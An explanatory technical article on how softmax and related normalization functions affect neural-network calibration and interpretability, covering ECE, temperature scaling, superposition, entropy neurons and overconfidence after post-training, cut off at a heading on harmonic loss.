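# How softmax and its alternatives affect calibration and interpretability in neural networks

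## What does a normalization function do in a neural network?

A neural network that classifies images or predicts words computes a raw score for each possible answer, then uses a normalization function to convert the scores into weights. The function takes any list of numbers and returns non-negative numbers that usually sum to one. (LayerNorm, despite its name, is a different operation that rescales a vector to a standard spread.) Nearly every network uses softmax as its normalization function, and people commonly take the largest softmax weight as a measure of how sure the network is.

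*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) tested a model that sorts brain scans into four classes, three for kinds of tumour and one for no tumour. Softmax gives each class a weight. Alshamlan added a rule that replaces the diagnosis with "unknown" if the largest weight is below 0.6, or if the entropy of the weights, which rises as they spread more evenly over the classes, is above 1.0. On 1,000 test images the model made 34 errors. The rule withheld 18 answers, of which 12 were wrong, so a withheld answer was about thirty times as likely to be wrong as an issued one. The model issued the other 22 errors as ordinary diagnoses, each with a top weight of at least 0.6. Alshamlan calls the result exploratory, partly because no record survives of which images were used to choose the two thresholds. Those images may have been the test images.

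### From scores to weights

The raw scores are called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and it means little alone, because a logit of 2 is high if the others are near 0 and low if they are near 10. The normalization function turns a vector of K logits into a probability vector, which is K non-negative numbers that sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. For three options it is a triangle, with complete certainty at each corner and an even split at the centre. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2018) defines a probability mapping function as any function from score vectors to this simplex, so softmax is one of many.

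Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

For the logits (2, 1, 0), softmax first computes the exponentials, which are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each by their sum, about 11.11, to get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A logit that is one point higher than another always gets about 2.72 times the weight.

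Every softmax weight is positive, because an exponential never reaches zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, regard this as a limitation and propose sparsemax, which can return exact zeros. The later entmax family includes both functions. Softmax weights also sum to one, so one weight can increase only if at least one other decreases. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the weights unchanged. For example, the logits (102, 101, 100) give the same weights as (2, 1, 0), because the extra factor of e^100 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

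It is debatable whether that last property is desirable. Softmax turns both (0, 1) and (100, 101) into about (0.27, 0.73). Laha and colleagues, discussing the same pair of vectors for sparsemax, argue that the second should come out closer to an even split, because a gap of 1 is small beside scores of 100. A function that responded only to the proportions between scores would do this, but they also point out that such a function has no defined value when all scores are zero and no limit on how sharply its output can change. Softmax instead ignores a shift in the logits and responds to their scale, so doubling the example to (4, 2, 0) raises the top weight from 0.67 to 0.87. Temperature, a positive number by which one divides the logits before softmax, works by changing this scale.

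Softmax is popular largely because it is convenient. Martins and Astudillo note that it is easy to compute and differentiate, and that the logarithm of its output yields a convex loss, which is easier to minimize during training.

### Three places, three meanings

Networks use softmax in the output layer, in attention and, more rarely, inside hidden layers. The arithmetic is the same in all three places, but the weight of 0.67 from the example above means something different in each.

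In the output layer, the options are possible answers, such as classes for an image classifier or, for a language model, the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. A weight of 0.67 is then a forecast that can be checked, because about two thirds of the many answers with that weight should be right. A language model makes a new forecast for every token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give the full sequence a probability of only 0.35, so researchers often correct for length. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes these probabilities from confidence a model states in words, such as "I am 80% sure". Either can be trustworthy when the other is not, and users normally see only the stated confidence.

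A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses attention to move information between tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, describes how the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To update a token, an attention head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token available to it. It divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in a key, applies softmax to get weights, and uses those weights to average the values. The paper suggests dividing because vectors with many entries can otherwise produce dot products so large that softmax hardly responds to small changes, and training stalls. If three tokens had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their values were the numbers 10, 20 and 30, the head would output 14.2. The weight of 0.67 is the first value's share in the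 average, so no later event can show it to be right or wrong.

The third use is as an activation function. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) replaces the usual activation function in a transformer's hidden layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, to make individual neurons easier for people to understand. SoLU multiplies each value in the layer by its own softmax weight. This shrinks smaller values by a larger factor, so 2, 1 and 0 become about 1.3, 0.2 and 0.

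A weight of exactly zero has different effects depending on where the function is used. In the output layer, it gives an answer zero probability, and if that answer is correct, the usual logarithmic loss becomes infinite. Martins and Astudillo therefore had to devise a new loss for sparsemax. In attention, a zero only leaves one token out of an average, and in SoLU it turns off one neuron for one input. So evidence that zeros make attention easier to interpret doesn't show that they improve output probabilities.

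### Features and superposition

In research on hidden layers, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. If the values of all neurons in a layer are treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, a feature is typically a direction in that space. Interpretation would be simple if every feature lay along the axis of a single neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report that some neurons do match features in this way, but that this seems rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

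One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two neurons that must represent amounts of red, green and blue. Assigning one colour to each neuron would leave one colour out. But the layer can instead give the colours three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue. Pure red then scores 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so a filter that sets negative numbers to zero leaves only red.

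The scheme fails when all three colours are present. For example, a dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two colours are active together, every point corresponds to a single mixture. Sparsity, meaning that features are rarely active, makes superposition practical.

Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks trained to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

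The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two concepts. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. For example, two features in a two-neuron layer may lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but rotating the axes gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do that for three colours in two dimensions.

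### Calibration and how to measure it

In the output layer, the main concern is whether the forecasts come true at the stated rate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) takes the largest softmax weight as the network's confidence and calls the network perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the answers with confidence p are right. For example, about 80 of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers and is separate from accuracy, so a model that always has confidence 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated.

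The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.8. Forty have a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, an accuracy of 0.6. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The average hides where the trouble lies, which is entirely among the confident answers. For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, which here is 0.1.

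ECE has well-known weaknesses. It considers only the top answer. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) compares two models that give the same image the same top probability, for "no creature", but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". ECE treats the two outputs as identical, though a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Pavlovic sorts nine predictions into five bins and gets an ECE of about 0.10. Sorting the same predictions into ten bins gives about 0.18, if 0.70 is counted in the bin that ends at 0.70.

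More important for safety, ECE does not measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pavlovic points out that if seven images in ten show cats, a model that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. Its confidence does not help find the mistakes, because it is the same for every image.

AUROC measures separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example of 100 answers it is about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. If every confidence in that example were replaced with 0.72, the model's overall accuracy, the ECE would improve from 0.06 to 0, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 and nobody could use the confidences to decide which answers to check. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences and would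 not change if all of them were too high by the same amount.

The Brier score is sensitive to both failings. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The original model scores 0.198 and the flattened one 0.202, which correctly ranks the original as better, though only slightly.

None of these measures is hard to compute on a benchmark with clear right answers, but developers rarely publish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

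### Kinds of uncertainty, and what the estimates are for

A low softmax weight can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty exists because several answers are possible, as when a scan is too blurred for anyone to classify or a question has more than one valid reply. Epistemic uncertainty exists because the model lacks knowledge, for instance of a tumour type missing from its training data. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. An even split between two classes could reflect either. Hasan, Martuza and Alghamdi (2026) observe in *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* that softmax does not explicitly distinguish them.

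Where safety is at stake, a system can use an uncertainty estimate to decline to answer, to spot unfamiliar input, or to flag likely errors for review by a doctor or by a second sensor in a car. The brain-scan system uses it to decline to answer. Software agents need something similar, since confidence can determine whether an agent acts, asks the user or stops. The top softmax weight is a simple and fairly effective baseline for spotting unfamiliar input, according to *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, but it is often too high when the data differ from those used in training.

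A method that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly. Hasan and colleagues compared four blood-smear classifiers on images they had degraded in twelve ways, and the classifiers' ranking varied with the type of damage and the measure. None of the 390 paired comparisons was statistically significant after correction, so the study is weak evidence for or against any one method and a better argument for testing each use separately.

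Sending the least confident tenth of answers to a reviewer requires only that confidence rank the answers well, but deciding whether a review is worth its cost requires the confidence values themselves to be accurate. Suppose a wrong answer costs as much as eight reviews, so review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above one in eight. In the worked example, the sixty answers at confidence 0.9 would all go out unchecked because their chance of error appears to be one in ten. Their actual error rate is one in five, which is high enough to justify review.

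## Why do softmax classifiers become overconfident?

Softmax can return any level of confidence short of certainty, so overconfidence has to come from the logits a network learns to produce. Developers usually train classifiers by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for each training example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. The loss is about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.05 at 0.95, and it is zero only at a probability of exactly 1.

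### How larger logits lower the loss

The probability of the right answer depends only on how far its logit lies above each of the others:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap₁) + exp(−gap₂) + …)

with one gap for each wrong answer. Finite gaps always leave p below 1, so some loss remains.

Suppose the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. Tripling them to (6, 3, 0) raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.95 and reduces the loss from 0.41 to 0.05. Tripling them again raises the probability to 0.9999. Each increase lowers the loss without changing the network's answer or improving its accuracy. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) derives the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. For the correct class's weights, the gradient is proportional to p − 1, where p is the probability assigned to that class. Its magnitude shrinks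 as p rises but never reaches zero.

Mistakes on the training data limit this growth. For example, if the second option were right, tripling the logits would raise the loss from 1.41 to 3.05. But once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all the logits lowers the loss on each example.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that when a flat boundary can separate the training classes, a linear classifier's weights grow without limit during training, because the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. They grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles them. The boundary also moves slowly towards the position that leaves the widest margin between the classes, which can improve accuracy on new data, so developers have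 a reason to keep training even as confidence rises. The proof extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting where a single layer is trained.

### Why the same loss should favour calibration

In theory, cross-entropy should produce calibrated models because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) explains that the best possible prediction for softmax with cross-entropy is the true distribution over the classes.

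Suppose a network cannot tell a large group of images apart and gives them all the logits (2, 1, 0), and that the three classes are correct for 67%, 24% and 9% of the images, respectively. The average loss is 0.83. Tripling the logits raises it to 1.33, because the loss decreases on images where the first class is correct, but this is outweighed by the increase on the other images.

The two cases differ in whether the network can tell the images apart. Training labels are normally one-hot, meaning they put all the probability on one class. A large network can learn each training image individually and become certain of its label, even if only 67% of new images of that kind belong to the class. With one-hot labels, the training target is certainty whatever normalization function the network uses, and overfitting allows the network to reach it.

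Unlimited data would remove the overfitting, but it would not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a two-class softmax on linear logits. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of each class is 0.5 in the overlap and 0 or 1 outside it, but logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest loss is badly calibrated, even though a constant forecast of 0.5, which has a higher loss, would be perfectly calibrated.

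Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its probabilities would lower its expected loss. If a yes-or-no classifier gives a probability of 0.7 to events that happen 60% of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. A deep network could represent such a remapping with a few extra layers, so they expect a well-trained network to have already learned any remapping that lowers the loss. They acknowledge that this step from the theorem to real networks is heuristic.

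But the condition concerns the loss on new data, and training lowers the loss on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why older image classifiers were poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small datasets so closely that their training loss fell well below their loss on new data. With massive datasets, the two losses are nearly the same.

### What happened to image classifiers

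The best-known evidence of overconfidence comes from a time when datasets were small. Guo and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-100, using 45,000 small images in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 0.049 on the test images. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues then varied the ResNet's design. Extra depth or width tended to reduce errors but raise the ECE. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration even well past the point of best accuracy. This fits the logit-scaling mechanism, because the penalty discourages large logits. Late in one training run, the loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They do not claim that any of these factors was the cause. But dividing the logits by a temperature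 chosen on held-out images cut the ResNet's ECE to 0.013, so most of the excess confidence was due to the scale of the logits.

Calibration did not keep getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. These included vision transformers, MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolutions nor attention), and BiT (a ResNet pretrained on large datasets). Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary test images. However, they were better calibrated on images that differed from the training data.

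The amount of data does not fully explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images and found no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE of one model size was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. This is weaker evidence against the overfitting account than it looks, because temperature scaling had already removed any error in overall scale and all the BiT models were fine-tuned on the same ImageNet images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters, since the best-calibrated families were not convolutional, but they call this speculation.

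### Confidence far from the training data

A network can be calibrated on familiar images and still be confident about inputs unlike anything it has seen. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is almost unavoidable for networks built from ReLUs and linear layers, a common design. A ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. These networks divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

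Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers moves it outwards along a straight line. Since the network has finitely many linear regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region, the gaps between logits grow linearly with distance, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this, because the same confidence is still reached further out.

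Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying random noise by larger and larger factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images because their pixel values exceeded the maximum. After the researchers forced the values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. The CIFAR-10 network was also confident about ordinary photographs outside its classes. Its confidence averaged 80% on pictures of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images.

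Softmax is only part of the cause. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance to the training examples, approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from the data, even though it uses the same softmax. They reduced overconfidence in ReLU networks by adding noise images to the training data and penalizing confidence on those images and on the variations of them that made the network most confident. For the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced average confidence from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images, average confidence stayed at 0.76.

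The theorem does not cover transformers, because attention is not linear within regions. Vision transformers also normally apply LayerNorm just before the output layer. This fixes the size of the last hidden vector, so the logits cannot keep growing as the input moves farther away, although they may still be large enough for near-certainty. Minderer and colleagues found that as images became more corrupted, calibration worsened more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for other model families.

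### Training fixes that keep softmax

Several methods stop the growth of the logits by changing the training target or the loss. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the probability away from the one-hot label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With three classes and ε = 0.1, the target becomes about (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit is ln 28, or about 3.3, above the others, so widening the gap further raises the loss. But label smoothing softens the labels of obvious and ambiguous images equally. If a network matched the target of 0.933 on new images but was right 99% of the time, it would be underconfident.

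Margin-based smoothing penalizes gaps between the top logit and the others only when they exceed a chosen margin. With a margin of 4, the logits (2, 1, 0) incur no penalty because the largest gap is 2. The logits (6, 3, 0) incur a penalty for the gap of 6, which exceeds the margin by 2. The network can still express different degrees of confidence through gaps below the margin.

Logit normalization divides the logit vector by its length during training. Both (2, 1, 0) and (6, 3, 0) become about (0.89, 0.45, 0), so scaling up the logits no longer lowers the loss. The method then divides the result by a fixed temperature, which limits confidence. With three classes, the maximum confidence is 0.63 at a temperature of 1 and above 0.9999 at 0.1.

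All three methods require the developer to choose a number in advance, and the best choice depends on how uncertain the answers really are. Correcting the logits after training avoids some of this guesswork, because held-out data determine the correction. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) cites earlier work in which temperature scaling was often more effective than label smoothing.

### Language models before and after post-training

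Language models allow a cleaner test of how much softmax itself contributes to overconfidence. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy on enormous amounts of text, much of which the model sees only once, which limits overfitting. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions without changing the output softmax, typically with supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by reinforcement learning.

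*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. It took the probabilities of the letters A to D directly from the softmax and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained (chat format) | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained (same prompt) | ECE, post-trained (chat format) |
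|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. With the prompt held constant, post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. Softmax alone cannot explain the post-trained models' overconfidence, since the pretrained models use it too. The comparison does not show whether a different normalization function would have limited the increase in ECE.

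It also does not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a proper scoring rule.

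That comparison was part of more than 650 evaluations on open-ended questions. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, while post-trained models were often overconfident. Asking pretrained models for written reasoning made them underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 samples.

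### Why rewards push confidence up

Reinforcement learning can have this effect when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and the model chooses A with probability q. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.6. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The model does best by always answering A, so its softmax probability for A rises to 1 even though A is right only 60% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an observation by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks also favour guessing, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

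Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make this argument for whole responses in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. A model rewarded for correct responses earns the most by putting all its probability on them, so nothing in the reward preserves uncertainty. The paper states that the optimum puts all the probability on a single correct response, which is slightly too strong, since splitting it among several correct responses would earn just as much. When they trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct mathematics, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy had improved.

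Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained the same Qwen3 models on 500 examples, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For the 8B model on commonsense questions, supervised fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 0.168 to 0.060, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 0.148 but improved accuracy more. The starting models were already overconfident and able to write out their reasoning, so they had probably already been post-trained. The two methods also differed in more than the loss, because only the models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before answering.

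Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. In at least 92% of cases, the model switched to the new answer, again with a probability close to 1. The softmax probability at the final token therefore measured how clearly the preceding text pointed to an answer, and doubt about the soundness of the reasoning did not affect it.

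Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward can restore some calibration, but it sometimes lowers accuracy. One method asks the model to state its confidence and includes a Brier score in the reward. Ma and colleagues found that it improved calibration but gave lower accuracy than rewarding correctness alone. They did better by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, which reduced the average ECE on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Yaldiz and colleagues kept the usual reward for the reasoning but trained the final answer token with cross-entropy, using an even split as the target whenever the answer was wrong. This lowered the 8B model's ECE on commonsense questions from 0.148 to 0.106, but also lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

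## What does temperature do, and can a network do without it?

Temperature determines how strongly softmax favours the highest logit. Dividing the logits (2, 1, 0) by a temperature of 2 gives (1, 0.5, 0), which lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51. Raising the temperature further brings the probabilities closer to an even split. A temperature below 1 increases the top probability, which approaches 1 as the temperature falls towards zero. Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so a developer can adjust the temperature of a trained network without affecting its accuracy.

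### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling uses this freedom to correct a network's confidence after training. The developer keeps the weights fixed, runs the network on held-out examples with known answers, and picks the single temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss. The deployed network uses that temperature. Xuan and colleagues note that temperature scaling remains a standard baseline for calibration because it is simple and effective and takes little computation.

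Suppose a two-class network always puts the logit of its chosen answer 4 above the other, so its confidence is always 0.98. If it is right on only 80% of the held-out images, the best temperature is about 2.9, which shrinks the gap to 1.39 and the confidence to 0.80. Temperature corrects errors in the overall scale of the logits, such as those that arise when training keeps enlarging them. This kind of error accounted for most of the excess confidence in the ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained.

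With three or more options, temperature can change which inputs the network is most confident about, even though it never reorders the answers for any one input. At a temperature of 1, the logits (4, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.965, and (3, 0, −20) give 0.953. At a temperature of 2, the first falls to 0.79 and the second only to 0.82, because the second has just one other option with a meaningful probability and the first has two. A system that sends its least confident answer to a reviewer would therefore send the second at a temperature of 1 and the first at a temperature of 2. Temperature also affects conformal prediction, which returns a set of likely answers instead of a single one.

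A single temperature cannot correct calibration errors that differ between inputs. Suppose a car's image classifier is right 88% of the time both by day and by night, but has a logit gap of 2 on daytime images and 4 on night images. Its daytime confidence of 0.88 is correct at a temperature of 1. Its night confidence of 0.98 is too high, and correcting it takes a temperature of 2, which would reduce the daytime confidence to 0.73. Separate temperatures would solve this if the system could tell day from night. But if two groups of images had the same logits and different accuracy, any adjustment based only on the logits would give both groups the same confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) might still be zero, because overconfidence in one group would cancel underconfidence in the other.

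The held-out examples must also resemble the inputs the network later receives. If the two-class network is used at a new hospital where its logit gap is still 4 but it is right only 60% of the time, its scaled confidence stays at 0.80. The correct temperature would now be about 10, but the developer can't tell this from the logits and needs either labelled examples from the new hospital or an assumption about how its data differ. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) deals with covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not. It groups answers by confidence and, within each group, penalizes differences between the estimated chance of being right on the old data and on the new.

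### How language models adjust their own temperature

A language model can change the scale of its logits from one token to the next, which has much the same effect as changing the temperature. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a small group of "entropy neurons" in the final layer does this. The name comes from earlier work, which found that these neurons change the entropy of the output probabilities but have little effect on the ranking of tokens.

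The layers of a transformer add their outputs to a running vector for each token. After the last layer, LayerNorm rescales this vector to a standard spread, and a matrix called the unembedding converts it into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, the vector has 768 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Stolfo and colleagues split the vector's space into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits through the unembedding, and found that roughly the last dozen have almost no effect. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

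Entropy neurons affect the output through LayerNorm. Suppose the rest of the vector has a standard deviation of 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular component with a standard deviation of 4. The total standard deviation is then 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². LayerNorm divides by 5 instead of 3, so the part of the vector that determines the logits shrinks to three fifths. Logits of (2, 1, 0) become (1.2, 0.6, 0), and the top probability falls from 0.67 to 0.54, as if the temperature had risen from 1 to 1.67.

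Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing one neuron at a time at its average activation and measuring the change in the loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test while holding the LayerNorm scale constant. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it. They also found similar neurons in other model families, including Pythia, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

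One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small hedges the model's predictions, slightly raising the loss when they are right and preventing very large losses when they are confidently wrong. Its effect is clearest on repeated text, where the model becomes confident because it can copy. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row and stopped the neuron from exceeding its average activation from the first half. The entropy in the second half then fell by up to 70%. The neuron responds to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. When the researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the first token instead, the neuron's activation dropped close to its first-half level.

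Stolfo and colleagues also found an internal control on confidence other than temperature. "Token frequency neurons" move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. When a model has no useful information about the next token, it can still do reasonably well by using those frequencies, whereas a very high temperature would make rare and common tokens equally likely.

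The main experiments measured entropy and loss, so they show that models can lower their confidence but not how much this improves calibration. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, provide more direct evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing each LayerNorm with a version that divides by a fixed number, which leaves entropy neurons with no scale to change. In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average raised the loss. In the modified model it had no effect. The modified model was also more confident, with average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53, and its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first ECE as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

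Disabling the entropy neurons probably explains only part of the increase in overconfidence. Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for that to be the only cause. The neurons also had a weaker effect in a control model that the researchers fine-tuned without removing LayerNorm, so fine-tuning itself changed how the model used them.

Removing LayerNorm made the models easier to analyse. Direct logit attribution, a common interpretability method, estimates how much each component contributes to a logit by assuming that the LayerNorm scale is fixed. It therefore misses the effect of entropy neurons, which work by changing that scale. In the original GPT-2 Small, the method's estimates for attention heads were wrong by about half the size of the true effects on average, but the error was zero once LayerNorm was removed.

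Entropy neurons don't obviously explain why post-training makes language models overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that pretrained models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. But neurons with the same weights may still activate differently, and the comparison did not cover activations.

Entropy neurons also do more than control temperature. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradict what they have learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and always took the most likely next token, a choice that temperature cannot change. Yet some answers changed when they fixed 12 entropy neurons in the model Phi-1.5 at their average values. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge,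 2.5% switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% when random sets of neurons were fixed instead. Of the answers that had come from the model's own knowledge, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. They conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but the effect is small.

### Harmonic loss: distances instead of dot products

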